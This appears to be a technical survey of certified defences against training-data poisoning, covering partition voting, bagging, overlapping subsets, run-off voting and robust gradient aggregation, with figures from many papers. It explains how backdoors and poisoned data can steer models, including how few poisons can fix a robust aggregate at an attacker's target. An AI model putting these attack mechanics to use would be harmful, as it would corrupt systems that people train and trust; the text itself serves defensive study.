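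The vote recovers much of the accuracy lost to partitioning. With 3,000 partitions, a typical MNIST base model is wrong half the time, but the ensemble is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread across nine other digits. Training is also faster than the number of models suggests. In an ensemble of 1,200 MNIST models, each took 20 seconds to train, for a total of less than seven hours on one graphics processor, and the trainer can split that work among many machines.

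These results offer mixed protection. The MNIST certificate covers poisoning of 0.75% of the training set, which is a substantial attack. The CIFAR-10 certificate covers only nine of 50,000 images, or 0.018%, and requires using an ensemble that misclassifies three in ten photographs.

The tradeoff between accuracy and certified robustness is worse on harder data. Wang and Feizi later tried the method on ImageNet, using 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network picked the right class 52.53% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three partitions, which allows a certificate against at most one inserted image, and to 18.29% with sixteen. The loss was smaller when the right class only had to be among the top 100 guesses. The single network met that standard 97.03% of the time and the sixteen-model ensemble 83.17%.

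Their experiment also measured computing time. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, the number of units in each layer, so they divided the width of each base model by √k. Training all sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. But classifying the 50,000 test images took about two minutes instead of 15 seconds, because each image had to go through sixteen models. For a service that answers millions of queries, the slower classification would matter more than the training time.

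Scarce labels are another obstacle. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* applied partitioning to Cora-ML, a network of research papers linked by citations, to be sorted into seven subjects. Splitting the labels into 80 partitions cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 partitions, the average base model would have four labelled papers from which to learn seven subjects. The proposed remedy is for each base model to use its own few labels and the links between papers to label more papers, then train on the result. This keeps the labels isolated, since no partition uses another's.

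Wang and Feizi suggest choosing k by training single models on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, which avoids training many ensembles. If the trainer has 100,000 examples and accuracy is still acceptable with 2,000, the data can be split into 50 partitions, which gives a certificate of at most 25. This method underestimates the ensemble's accuracy, because an ensemble usually does better than its members, but in their tests the difference was small wherever the ensemble was accurate enough to be useful.

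Partitioning may already be close to optimal. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, because N/n models trained on n examples each can certify a prediction against half of N/n poisoned examples if they all vote correctly. If the conjecture is true, stronger guarantees have to come mainly from models that learn from less data, and refinements such as the overlapping training subsets in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* can improve only the constant.

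### One attack on many inputs

The median certificates above assume the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image, but a real attacker poisons the training set once. Ten inserted images might change any one of the weaker predictions on CIFAR-10, but the same ten will probably not change all of them, because different test images depend on the votes of different base models.

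*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore derives a collective certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation. The certificate fixes one budget for the whole attack and guarantees that at least a certain share of test inputs will stay correct, whichever examples the attacker chooses. This suits a trainer who worries about general sabotage. If the attacker targets a single input, such as one person's loan application, only the certificate for that input is relevant.

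Ensembles can also offer weak resistance to attacks that are too large for any certificate to cover. Wang and Feizi stamped a black square on 32 random ImageNet training images and relabelled them all as one class. That is far more poisoned images than a three-partition ensemble can be certified against, but the backdoor worked on 54% of stamped test images with the ensemble, compared with 70% with a single network. With 384 poisoned images, it worked about 98% of the time in both cases. The ensemble was also a third less accurate than the single network.

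### When only the labels can be poisoned

Sometimes the attacker can change labels but not the data they describe. For example, a company might photograph its own products and pay outsiders to label the images. In such cases, Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version lets every base model learn from all the images, but only from the labels in its own partition.

In practice, one network first learns to describe images without using labels. Levine and Feizi used two existing techniques, one in which the network learns to predict how far a picture has been rotated and another in which it learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. All the base models use the same descriptions, so training one on its partition is a small task, such as fitting a linear classifier to a few dozen labelled examples.

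On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the ensemble's accuracy was 89.02%, compared with 44.52% for the ordinary version. The median certificate was 392 changed labels, compared with 175 for an earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues. With 50 partitions, the median certificate was 25, the maximum possible, because nearly every base model voted for the right class on at least half of the test images. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the median was 645 changed labels.

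These figures assume a weaker attacker and clean images, so the rise from nine to 392 is not an improvement in the defence against inserted images. An attacker who can add images can influence the shared descriptions, and through them every base model at once. Levine and Feizi's method of forming partitions in this version also relies on clean images. They sort all the images and deal them out in turn, so one extra image would shift every later image into a different partition. Dealing keeps the partitions equal in size, but a hash that ignores labels does almost as well, with a median of 387 on CIFAR-10 instead of 392. The hash is the better choice for a trainer with any doubts about the images, though it doesn't protect the shared descriptions.

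An extreme case shows how much the defence can depend on clean images. To separate handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi gave each of the 13,007 training images its own partition. A program first grouped the images into two clusters without using their labels. Each base model then used its one labelled image to classify test images, giving the same label to those in the same cluster and the opposite label to the rest. The ensemble was right 95.5% of the time, and every correct answer was safe against 5,952 changed labels, or 45.8% of them. The clustering had already separated the two digits, so the labels were needed only to identify which cluster was which. An attacker who could add images might change the clusters, and the certificate would not apply.

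Data from the web seldom meet this condition, because whoever writes the caption has usually supplied the picture too.

### Certificates that look inside the base models

Vote counting assumes that a single bad example or label in a base model's partition is enough to change that model's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption and argue that it often understates how robust a prediction is, since one example rarely changes a model that much.

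Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each base model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. They then find the fewest label changes that would flip the ensemble's answer. Suppose ten models choose between two classes, the vote is seven to three, and the leading class wins ties. The attacker has to flip three models, so counting votes alone gives a certificate of 2. If the three easiest to flip need 40, 50 and 60 changed labels, the attack takes 150, and the certificate is 149.

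This changes the advice about k, the number of partitions. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 changed labels with ten partitions, whereas counting votes alone could certify at most five. With 1,000 partitions and the same kind of model, the median was 173. In some of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than any ensemble, so partitioning may not help when the base model is already robust to changed labels.

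There are good reasons not to give up large ensembles yet. Levine and Feizi's original figure of 392 is higher than 219, even though it comes from a stricter measure that includes misclassified images. The improvement therefore holds for one type of base model but not for the best known result. It also depends on strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from following individual examples too closely. With weak regularisation, adding partitions helped at first.

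The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training reduces to a simpler mathematical problem. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use looser bounds. Their certificates also cover only changed labels, so a trainer worried about inserted documents or images still depends on counting votes.

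## Choosing a variant: overlapping subsets, random subsets and other vote rules

Partition voting is one of several defences that train many base models on small parts of the data and combine their votes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, described these defences as variants of bagging and called them the only certified defences against poisoned examples that work with every kind of base model. Some variants change how the trainer draws the subsets, and others change how the models' outputs are combined into one answer. The trainer can also leave the ensemble unchanged and calculate more carefully what an attack could do to it.

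### Random subsets

Although one bad example can reach several of bagging's random subsets, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging has a certificate anyway. Suppose the collection holds N examples and each base model trains on s of them, drawn with replacement (the same example can come up twice). If an attacker edits r examples, a random subset contains at least one of them with probability

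1 − (1 − r/N)^s.

In the worst case, every model trained on a subset affected by the poisoning switches its vote from the winning class to its closest rival. The answer is therefore safe as long as the probability that a subset is affected is less than half the winner's lead in vote share.

MNIST has 60,000 training images. If an attacker edits 100 of them and each model trains on a random subset of 100, about 15.4% of subsets contain an edited image, so the winning label needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on subsets of this size and certified correct answers for 91.1% of the test digits against 100 poisoned examples.

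Their formulas require the winner to lead by only about 18 points if the attacker can only insert images, and about 15 if the attacker can only delete them. Deletions can reduce the winner's votes but can't add to a rival's. Insertions do add votes for a rival, but the attacker can't choose which honest examples they displace, so every class loses votes in proportion to its total.

Jia and colleagues also proved that the certificate is tight if one assumes nothing about how the base models learn. For any number of poisoned examples above the certified number, there is some learning algorithm with the same vote shares, and some set of poisoned examples, for which the answer changes or the vote ties. To certify a larger number from the same votes, a trainer has to know more about the base models.

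With random subsets, training the base models can also involve randomness, so the trainer does not need the fixed seeds, sorted data or deterministic GPU routines that the proof for partition voting requires. But the random draws must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them in advance could poison the examples that appear in the most subsets.

The drawback is that the certificate is only probably correct. The theorem is about the vote shares over all possible subsets, and there are far too many of those to train on, so the trainer trains a sample of models and puts confidence limits around the shares. Jia and colleagues allowed a total risk of 0.1% that any of the certificates for their 10,000 test images was wrong, which makes the limits wide. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for one digit and 300 for another, the observed lead is 40 points, but at that level of confidence the trainer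 can rely on a lead of only about 23, which is too small to certify against 100 edits. Training more models narrows the limits. If a service answers new queries indefinitely, the risk that at least one certificate is wrong keeps growing.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* compares published results on CIFAR-10. Partition voting certified more than 46% of test images against ten poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, while methods based on random subsets certified less than 40% and less than 25%. The comparison somewhat favors partition voting because its certificate counts an edit as two changes, while the bagging certificate counts it as one. The partition figure for ten edited images is therefore about 34%. On MNIST, partition voting with 1,200 partitions certifies 86.45% of digits against 200 insertions and deletions, or 100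 edits. Bagging certifies 91.1%, though with different networks. Random subsets are therefore worth considering when the attacker can rewrite existing data. When the main worry is strangers adding new data, partition voting has the better record, and its certificates hold with certainty.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds a certificate against attackers who alter both the training set and the test input, as in a backdoor attack.

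### Random groups of sources

The same choice exists when the budget is a number of sources. Cao and colleagues used FLCert-D, one version of their system, for their federated-learning results with fixed groups. The other version, FLCert-P, draws the members of each group at random, so a client can belong to several groups.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each group has ten members. With fixed groups, there are 100 votes and the attacker can corrupt at most 20 of them. With random groups, about 18% contain a malicious client, rather than 20%, because some contain more than one. The confidence limits can easily cancel this small advantage, since they reduced the lead by 17 points in the MNIST example. Random groups also require more work from the clients. If the server trains 1,000 random groups of ten, the average client takes part in ten training runs instead of one. Fixed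 groups look like the better default for federated learning.

### Overlapping subsets

Finite Aggregation gets some of the benefit of overlap without the randomness. It hashes the training data into kd pieces, where k and d are whole numbers the trainer chooses. It then copies each piece into d of kd subsets, following a fixed pattern that does not depend on the data. One base model trains on each subset, and all kd models vote. Every subset contains d pieces, which is 1/k of the data, so each base model gets as much data as it would with k ordinary partitions. With d = 1, the method is ordinary partition voting.

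Letting one bad example into more models can help, and the paper uses a small example to explain why. Six models trained on separate partitions classify a picture, and three vote "cat", one "dog", one "deer" and one "bird". One poisoned example can change a "cat" vote to "dog", which ties the two classes at 2–2.

With k still at 6 but d = 2, there are twelve models. If the vote shares stay the same, six models vote "cat" and two vote for each of the other animals. Each piece of data goes to two neighbouring models, and in this example neighbours always vote differently: cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, and so on. A poisoned example corrupts two models, but only one of them was voting "cat". At worst "cat" loses one vote and "dog" gains two, so "cat" still wins 5–4. If both neighbours had voted "cat", the poison could have tied the vote at 4–4, and overlap would not have helped.

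The general certificate uses this extra information about who shares data with whom. For each piece, let a be the share of its d models that vote for the winner and b the share that vote for a given rival. Poisoning that piece can reduce the winner's lead over that rival by at most

(1 + a − b)/k.

This value is 2/k, the same as for an ordinary partition, only if all d models vote for the winner. To certify an answer against r poisoned examples, the trainer adds up the r largest of these values and checks that the total does not exceed the winner's lead, with a small allowance for ties. The trainer repeats the check for every rival answer. For a given set of votes, the certified guarantee is never weaker than it would be if every example were assigned 2/k.

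Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a certified correct answer by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, while accuracy on clean data barely changed. All three maxima came from d = 32, which requires training 32 times as many models and running them all on every query (1,600 networks instead of 50 on CIFAR-10 with k = 50). About 38% of test images got a larger certificate than plain vote counting would give with the same models, usually by a single example.

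As d approaches infinity, each example appears in a random 1/k of the subsets, and Finite Aggregation becomes a form of bagging. The finite version needs no confidence limits because its subsets are fixed and a model can be trained on every one.

### A run-off between the top two classes

In a plain vote, models that choose neither of the two leading classes do nothing to protect the winner. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between those two. This needs no extra training, because most classifiers calculate a score for every class before naming the highest. If the leading classes are "heron" and "stork", a model that first chose "crane" votes in the second round for whichever of the two it scored higher.

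In the earlier vote, "heron" got 30 votes, "stork" 14 and "crane" 6, and the certificate was 8 when "heron" won ties. If five of the six "crane" models score "heron" above "stork", the second round ends 35–15 and the certificate rises to 10. If all six prefer "stork", the second round ends 30–20 and the certificate falls to 5. The method only helps if most of the models that voted for neither finalist prefer the right class. They usually do, since choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among ten.

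The certificate also has to cover attacks that the two-round vote makes possible. An attacker could eliminate "heron" in the first round by raising both rivals above it. In this example that takes 14 changed votes, three to "stork" and eleven to "crane", which leaves "heron" with 16 votes and each rival with 17. Or the attacker could push "crane" past "stork" in the first round, if "crane" would do better against "heron" in the second. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how much poisoning each route requires and use the smallest.

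Adding a run-off to ordinary partition voting raised the certified share of test images by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on traffic signs. The gains were largest against large attacks. Against small attacks they were slight, and occasionally negative, because the scores from models whose first choice was eliminated are less reliable and sometimes overturn a correct first-round result.

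### Spending computing time on each partition

Rezaei and colleagues describe a simpler option than overlapping subsets for a trainer with computing time to spare. They call it boosted partition voting and credit the idea to an anonymous reviewer. For each partition, the trainer trains d models from different random seeds and averages their scores to get one vote. A poisoned example can still change only one vote, but each vote depends less on the random seed of any single model.

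The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with k = 50. Results with more than 50 networks also use d = 16. The last three columns show the share of test images whose correct answer is certified against the stated number of insertions and deletions.

| Method | Networks trained | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| Partition voting with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% |
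| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 22.08% |
| Boosted partition voting | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 25.97% |
| Boosted partition voting with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 27.47% |

The run-off is the obvious first step because it needs no extra training. With only 50 networks, it beats Finite Aggregation with 800 against ten or more changes. In a similar comparison with 250 partitions, training for the run-off took about three hours on one graphics processor, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took about 47. If there is time to train 800 networks, using them as extra models for each partition works better in the first comparison than using them for overlap, especially against larger attacks. But on CIFAR-10 with k = 250, Finite Aggregation was ahead against ten changes.

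Rezaei and colleagues report gains of about 12 to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, the best earlier method. Most of that comes from boosting rather than from the run-off. The 27-point gain is for CIFAR-10 with k = 50, d = 32 and up to 20 changes. In that setting, Finite Aggregation certified 19.93% of images, boosting alone 46.95%, and boosting with the run-off 47.61%.

The 46.95% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. Going from 16 to 32 models per partition added 21 points in this setting, but doubling the number of models added less than one point in every other setting they tested. The gains of about 13 points on MNIST and 14 on traffic signs are a more reliable estimate of the combined effect of boosting and the run-off.

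Those were the best certified results against general poisoning when the paper appeared in 2023. The larger certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues cover only changed labels.

### One attack against a whole test set

All the certified shares above were calculated by checking each test input separately, which overstates the damage a single attack can do.

Suppose six models vote on the labels of two photographs, and the right answer wins ties. On the first photograph, models 1, 2 and 3 are right, models 4 and 5 agree on a wrong answer, and model 6 gives a different wrong answer. On the second, models 4, 5 and 6 are right, models 1 and 2 agree on a wrong answer, and model 3 gives a different wrong answer. An attacker with one poisoned example can change the first result by corrupting model 1, 2 or 3, and the second by corrupting model 4, 5 or 6, so neither photograph has a certificate against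 one poisoned example when checked separately. But corrupting any single model can't change both results, so at least one of the two will stay correct.

The Finite Aggregation paper measured this difference for attacks with one poisoned example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 ordinary partitions, accuracy on clean data was 70.15%. Checking images separately guaranteed 67.85% accuracy under attack, while searching for the worst single example guaranteed 68.79%. One poisoned example could therefore lower accuracy by at most 1.36 points, rather than the 2.30 points suggested by the separate certificates. On MNIST, the two calculations gave the same result.

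Searching is easy for one poisoned example, because there are only 50 partitions it could reach. With ten poisoned examples, there are about ten billion combinations. Chen and colleagues turned the search into an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and solved it to find the largest number of predictions that one attack could change at once. In one test of ordinary bagging on 10,000 inputs, separate certificates guaranteed that 2,737 predictions would stay the same under the smallest attack tried, while the collective certificate guaranteed 3,621.

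Against larger attacks, both numbers were zero. Chen and colleagues traced the weakness to random sampling, which lets some examples influence many more models than others. They proposed hash bagging, which uses a hash to choose the subsets and puts the same limit on how many models each example can influence. It kept some guarantees at attack sizes where ordinary bagging had none. For a trainer, changing how the subsets are chosen seems to matter more than refining the calculation, though a collective certificate is still worth computing to find out how far overall accuracy could fall.

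### How much better any scheme could do

Each of these refinements except boosting adds only a few percentage points. One reason may be a limit on how many poisoned examples any defense can tolerate. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, this limit is about N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs. If the attacker poisons that many, a random sample of n examples will contain about one poisoned example on average.

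*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves matching limits in some idealised problems. In one, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into groups and only has to learn each group's label. With 100 equally common classes, it needs around 100 random examples to see one from a given class. An attacker can swap the labels of two classes by changing about 2% of the data, and the learner then cannot tell which labels are genuine. In another, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. With m possible inputs, it needs around m examples to see a given one, and the attacker only has to relabel the copies of that input, which make up 1/m of the data.

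The paper's more general argument is about two possible worlds with different right answers. If their data differ in a share δ of examples, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who changes a share δ of the data can make one look like the other. The paper applies this argument to a third problem, in which each class is a round cloud of points that follows a bell curve.

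That third proof seems to leave a gap, because 1/δ is only a lower bound on the number of examples needed. Distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are very close takes on the order of 1/δ² examples. The conjecture would then put the limit at around δ²N poisoned examples, but the attack in the proof uses δN, which is far more when δ is small. A learner that estimates each centre by a median should withstand δ²N poisoned examples, since they would move the median too little to matter. The conjecture therefore seems to set the limit too low for inputs that lie almost exactly between two classes, and partition voting may be much weaker than the best possible defence.

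The conjecture is unproven for real images and text. Even if it holds there, another scheme could still beat partition voting by a constant factor, which would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose N is 50,000 and the base learner needs 1,000 examples to give the right answer a 40-point lead. Fifty partitions then give a certificate of 10, while the conjectured limit is some constant times 50, so a scheme several times better could still exist. The conjecture rules out a scheme whose advantage over partition voting keeps growing as the data grow.

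The paper also tested how much a defence gains when its base models need less data. It used AutoAugment, a ready-made set of rules for altering training images so that a network sees more variety. The base models then needed about half as many images for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as many on traffic signs. The trainer could therefore use more partitions, and at similar accuracy the ensemble could withstand roughly twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. This improvement was much larger than any from overlap or the run-off, but the networks also trained for three to five times as many passes through their data.

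A defence that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours in the training set withstood many more poisoned images than partition voting, at least for users willing to accept low accuracy. It needed fewer training examples because it compared images by hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. Partition voting gave similar protection when its base model was a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the same features.

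The conjecture is less useful for predicting how vulnerable a particular dataset is. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, point out that n is usually unknown and that the conjecture can greatly overstate the threat from attackers who only insert data and only want to raise the overall error rate. They ran the best known attacks of this kind on undefended linear classifiers, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Error rose by less than four percentage points in telling handwritten 6s from 9s, but by more than 30 points in telling spam from legitimate email in the Enron dataset. Their analysis suggests that a dataset resists such attacks when its classes are compact and far apart and the attacker has little freedom in what to submit. A trainer with data like that may not need partitions to protect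 average accuracy, but the result doesn't show that the data would resist a backdoor or an attack on one chosen input.

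## When only one model can be trained: combining gradients source by source

Voting works only if each base model can learn something useful from its own share of the data. When the sources are too small for that, or the trainer can train and run only one model, the alternative is source-based learning.

This method combines one gradient per source at every step. With 1,000 sources and a million parameters, storing the gradients takes four gigabytes of memory (a billion numbers at four bytes each).

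### Four aggregation rules

Hoang considers four robust rules. To see how they differ, suppose a model has two parameters and receives gradients from five sources. Four sources are honest and send (2, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 1), which average (2, 1.75). The fifth is corrupt and sends (2, 93).

| Rule | How it combines the gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds them up and divides by five | (2, 20) |
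| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of each coordinate separately | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | (2, 2) |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients | (2, 2) |
| Clipped mean | Shrinks every gradient longer than a limit Δ to length Δ, then averages (here Δ = 4) | (1.6, 2.2) |

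If the corrupt source sends 9,300 instead of 93, the second coordinate of the plain average rises to about 1,861, while the other results stay the same to one decimal place. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end here because the trainer expects one corrupt source, and it would drop more if the trainer expected more.

The geometric median is like the balance point of a tug of war in which every gradient pulls with the same strength, however far away it is. At (2, 2), the gradient (1, 2) pulls left, (3, 2) pulls right, (2, 1) pulls down and the corrupt gradient pulls up, so the pulls cancel. No simple formula gives the geometric median, so a computer has to approximate it. Hoang warns that attackers can exploit this, because the error of the best known algorithms grows with the total distance to the inputs. Keeping the error small lets an attacker slow the calculation as much as they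 like.

### Controlling the model without controlling the gradient

Attackers cannot move the geometric median or the clipped mean arbitrarily far as long as most sources are honest. But Hoang's main theorem gives conditions under which attackers can still choose the parameters that training converges to.

The theorem is about linear and logistic regression in which every example counts as its own source. Let D be the number of parameters, H the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. The honest feature vectors must be isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose that

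- D ≥ 1,024,
- H ≥ 6,272 D ln D, and
- D ≥ 169 H²/P².

Then for any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/D, there are P poisoned examples that make the combined gradient exactly zero at the target, so training that reaches the target stops there. This is arbitrary model manipulation, which a single poisoned example can achieve against an undefended linear regression. The result holds for any labelling of the honest examples, so cleaner labels do not help.

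For the geometric median, the attacker can use examples that the target model already fits perfectly. In linear regression, these can have any features x, as long as the label is the target's prediction. Their gradients at the target are all zero. In the tug of war, a gradient exactly at the median can resist a pull of up to 1 in any direction, so the P poisons hold the median at zero unless the honest pulls add up to more than P.

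If the honest examples all pulled in the same direction, they would easily outweigh the poisons, because H is much larger than P. But each honest example's gradient points along its own feature vector (or directly opposite), and in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. On average, at most about 0.8/√D of each honest example's pull is along any one direction, including the one that would correct the model. With 10,000 parameters, that is 0.008, so a million honest examples pull in that direction with a combined strength of only about 8,000. About 8,000 poisons, or 0.8%, are therefore enough to hold the median in place.

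The attack on the clipped mean uses gradients that all point the same way and cancel the sum of the honest ones. The rest of the calculation is the same for both rules. The combined pull of the honest gradients is roughly H/√D, so P poisons can match it once D reaches about H²/P². Hoang suspects that any reasonable aggregation rule has this problem, but the theorem covers only these two rules.

### How large the model has to be

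If there are 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the theorem applies to models with at least 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million, parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if their training data come from the web. But for a model of that size, the second condition requires about 150 billion honest examples, and therefore 1.5 billion poisoned ones.

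Hoang remarks that the result also holds with fewer honest examples if P ≥ 728√(H ln D). The constant should apparently be about 1,030, because the printed one omits a factor of √2 that appears in the proof. With 1.7 million parameters and a billion honest examples, the corrected formula requires about 123 million poisons, or 12% of the honest total.

These demanding numbers come from the proof's loose constants, and the attack itself needs much less. Hoang bounds the useful part of each honest pull by 12/√D, when it is really at most about 0.8/√D, and then adds 1/√D for chance variation. Squaring the total of 13 gives the 169. With the sharper value, the combined honest pull is typically no more than about

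√(H + 0.64 H²/D).

For a million honest examples and 10,000 poisons, this falls below P at about 6,400 parameters, so a trainer who expects 1% poison should not treat 1.7 million parameters as a safe limit. In very large models the second term almost disappears, and about √H poisons are enough, or 1,000 for a million honest examples.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches the target. Hoang points out that the attacker can draw the poisons' features from the same distribution as the honest ones, which makes the two impossible to tell apart by features. But such poisons may hold the model at the target only weakly. When the model is a small step away, their pulls scatter as widely as the honest ones do, and the honest examples outnumber them. An attacker would probably do better with features that all point along the line from the honest model to the target,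 since those poisons would pull in the same direction, but they would also be much easier to spot.

A penalty on large parameters limits which targets the attacker can reach. Suppose the trainer adds λ times the current parameters to the combined gradient, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The clipped mean is never longer than Δ, so it can't balance this pull for any parameter vector longer than Δ/λ. The attacker can still reach targets closer to zero.

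### Experiments with fewer parameters

The theorem suggests that making a model smaller helps defend it against poisoning. Hoang tested this on simulated data with 5,000 honest examples, where the first features mattered most, and trained each model on only the first d features. The true model had 5,000 parameters for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression.

These experiments used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which do not in general let attackers manipulate the model arbitrarily. The attackers' gradients pushed the model directly away from the correct parameters, with a multiplier of 1,000.

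As d grew, the error first fell, because the model could use more information, and then rose. Eventually the trained model did worse than one with all its parameters set to zero. The more poisoned examples there were, the smaller the best value of d. In linear regression, two poisoned examples out of 5,002 badly harmed the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median was more robust, but less than 1% poison could still do serious damage, for example to logistic regression with 1,000 parameters.

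Two poisons can do this much harm even though the trimmed mean removes the two highest and two lowest values in each coordinate. If both poisons are at the top, the trainer removes them along with the two lowest honest values, which raises the average slightly. A similar small shift in the attacker's favour occurs in every coordinate. With as many parameters as examples, the honest data also constrain some parts of the model only weakly.

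Hoang found the same U-shaped error curves on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each model passed the images through d fixed random features, and Hoang trained only a linear classifier on top, using the trimmed mean. The largest models did very badly even though poison never exceeded 1% of the data. The setting with 60 poisoned examples amounted to one poisoned gradient in each batch of 1,000.

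The simulated attackers were stronger than most real ones. They sent gradients directly and could choose new ones at every step, whereas someone who poisons a dataset must choose the examples before training starts. The results are good evidence that robust rules become weaker as models grow, but they probably overstate how much damage two poisoned examples could do.

### One gradient per source

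So far, each example has counted as its own source. Grouping examples by source stops an attacker from gaining influence by uploading more data. It also means that an honest source's gradient averages many examples, so it points closer to the right direction than a single example's would.

Hoang estimates how much this helps. If a source supplies N examples and N is smaller than D, its gradient lies in a random N-dimensional part of the space. The share of its pull that points the right way can then grow to about √(N/D), compared with 1/√D for a single example. If H and P now count sources, and every honest source supplies N_S examples, attackers could choose the model once D reaches roughly

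N_S H²/P²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. This is a conjecture. Hoang could not extend the part of the proof that deals with chance variation, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

If 1% of sources are corrupt and each honest source supplies 1,000 examples, the estimated threshold rises from about 10,000 parameters to about 10 million. If each honest source supplied as many examples as the model has parameters, attackers would need as many corrupt sources as there are honest ones.

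When sources differ in size, the formula replaces N_S with the square of the average √N, which can be much smaller than the average N. If 99% of accounts supply one example each and 1% supply 10,000 each, the average is about 101 examples, but the formula uses about 4. If the conjecture is right, a few large contributors do little to protect a system in which most accounts supply very few examples. Merging small accounts would give each gradient more data, but with the same drawback as in voting.

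### When honest sources disagree

The conjecture assumes that all honest sources would label the same input the same way. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that disagreement among honest sources (heterogeneity) is the main obstacle to secure training.

Some of the difference between sources' gradients comes from small samples. If a model has D parameters and σ measures how much each coordinate of the gradient varies between examples, the gradient from m examples typically differs from the source's true gradient by about σ√(D/m). With a million parameters and 100 examples, that is 100σ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this empirical heterogeneity, and it shrinks as sources supply more data. More data does not reduce fundamental heterogeneity, which comes from real disagreement between people, such as how they would complete a sentence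 about vaccines or the greatest tennis player.

A small example shows why this helps attackers. Suppose ten sources each report one number, and exactly one of them is corrupt. Nine report 0 and one reports 10. If the source that reported 10 is corrupt, the honest average is 0. If that source is honest but unusual, and one of the other nine is corrupt, the honest average is 10/9, or about 1.11. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule can distinguish the two. Whatever number a rule returns is off by at least 5/9, or about 0.56, in one of them.

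El-Mhamdi and colleagues state this for lists of any length. If f of N sources are corrupt and every honest gradient has length at most Δ, no rule can guarantee an error below about fΔ/(N − f). They calculate that with one corrupt user in 1,000 and a trillion parameters, no rule can guarantee a squared error below about a million. This figure is large because they assume that gradients grow longer as parameters are added. It corresponds to an error of about 0.001 in each coordinate, and the total error is only 0.1% of Δ.

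Small errors matter most near the end of training. By then the average of the honest gradients is close to zero, but individual sources still disagree, so a corrupt source can distort the result as much as before. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that depends on this disagreement. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest source's gradient and the honest average. A rule is ρ-robust if its result is never more than ρξ from that average. Under standard assumptions, training with such a rule settles where the average squared length of the honest gradient is on the order of ρ²ξ².

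If a share δ of sources is corrupt, no rule can have ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most one third, or below 1 when δ is between one third and one half. With 10% of sources corrupt, for example, ρ must be at least 0.125. Once half the sources are corrupt, no ρ-robust rule exists. The ρ-robustness guarantee, like the one Konstantinov and colleagues proved, covers only average error on honest data, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

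### From gradient attacks to poisoned data

Most research on robust aggregation assumes that attackers can send any gradient they like, as Hoang's simulated attackers did. Engineers have objected that this assumption is unrealistic when the trainer computes the gradients or trusts the machines that do. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, in one setting, poisoned data can do the same harm as arbitrary gradients, so the objection fails there.

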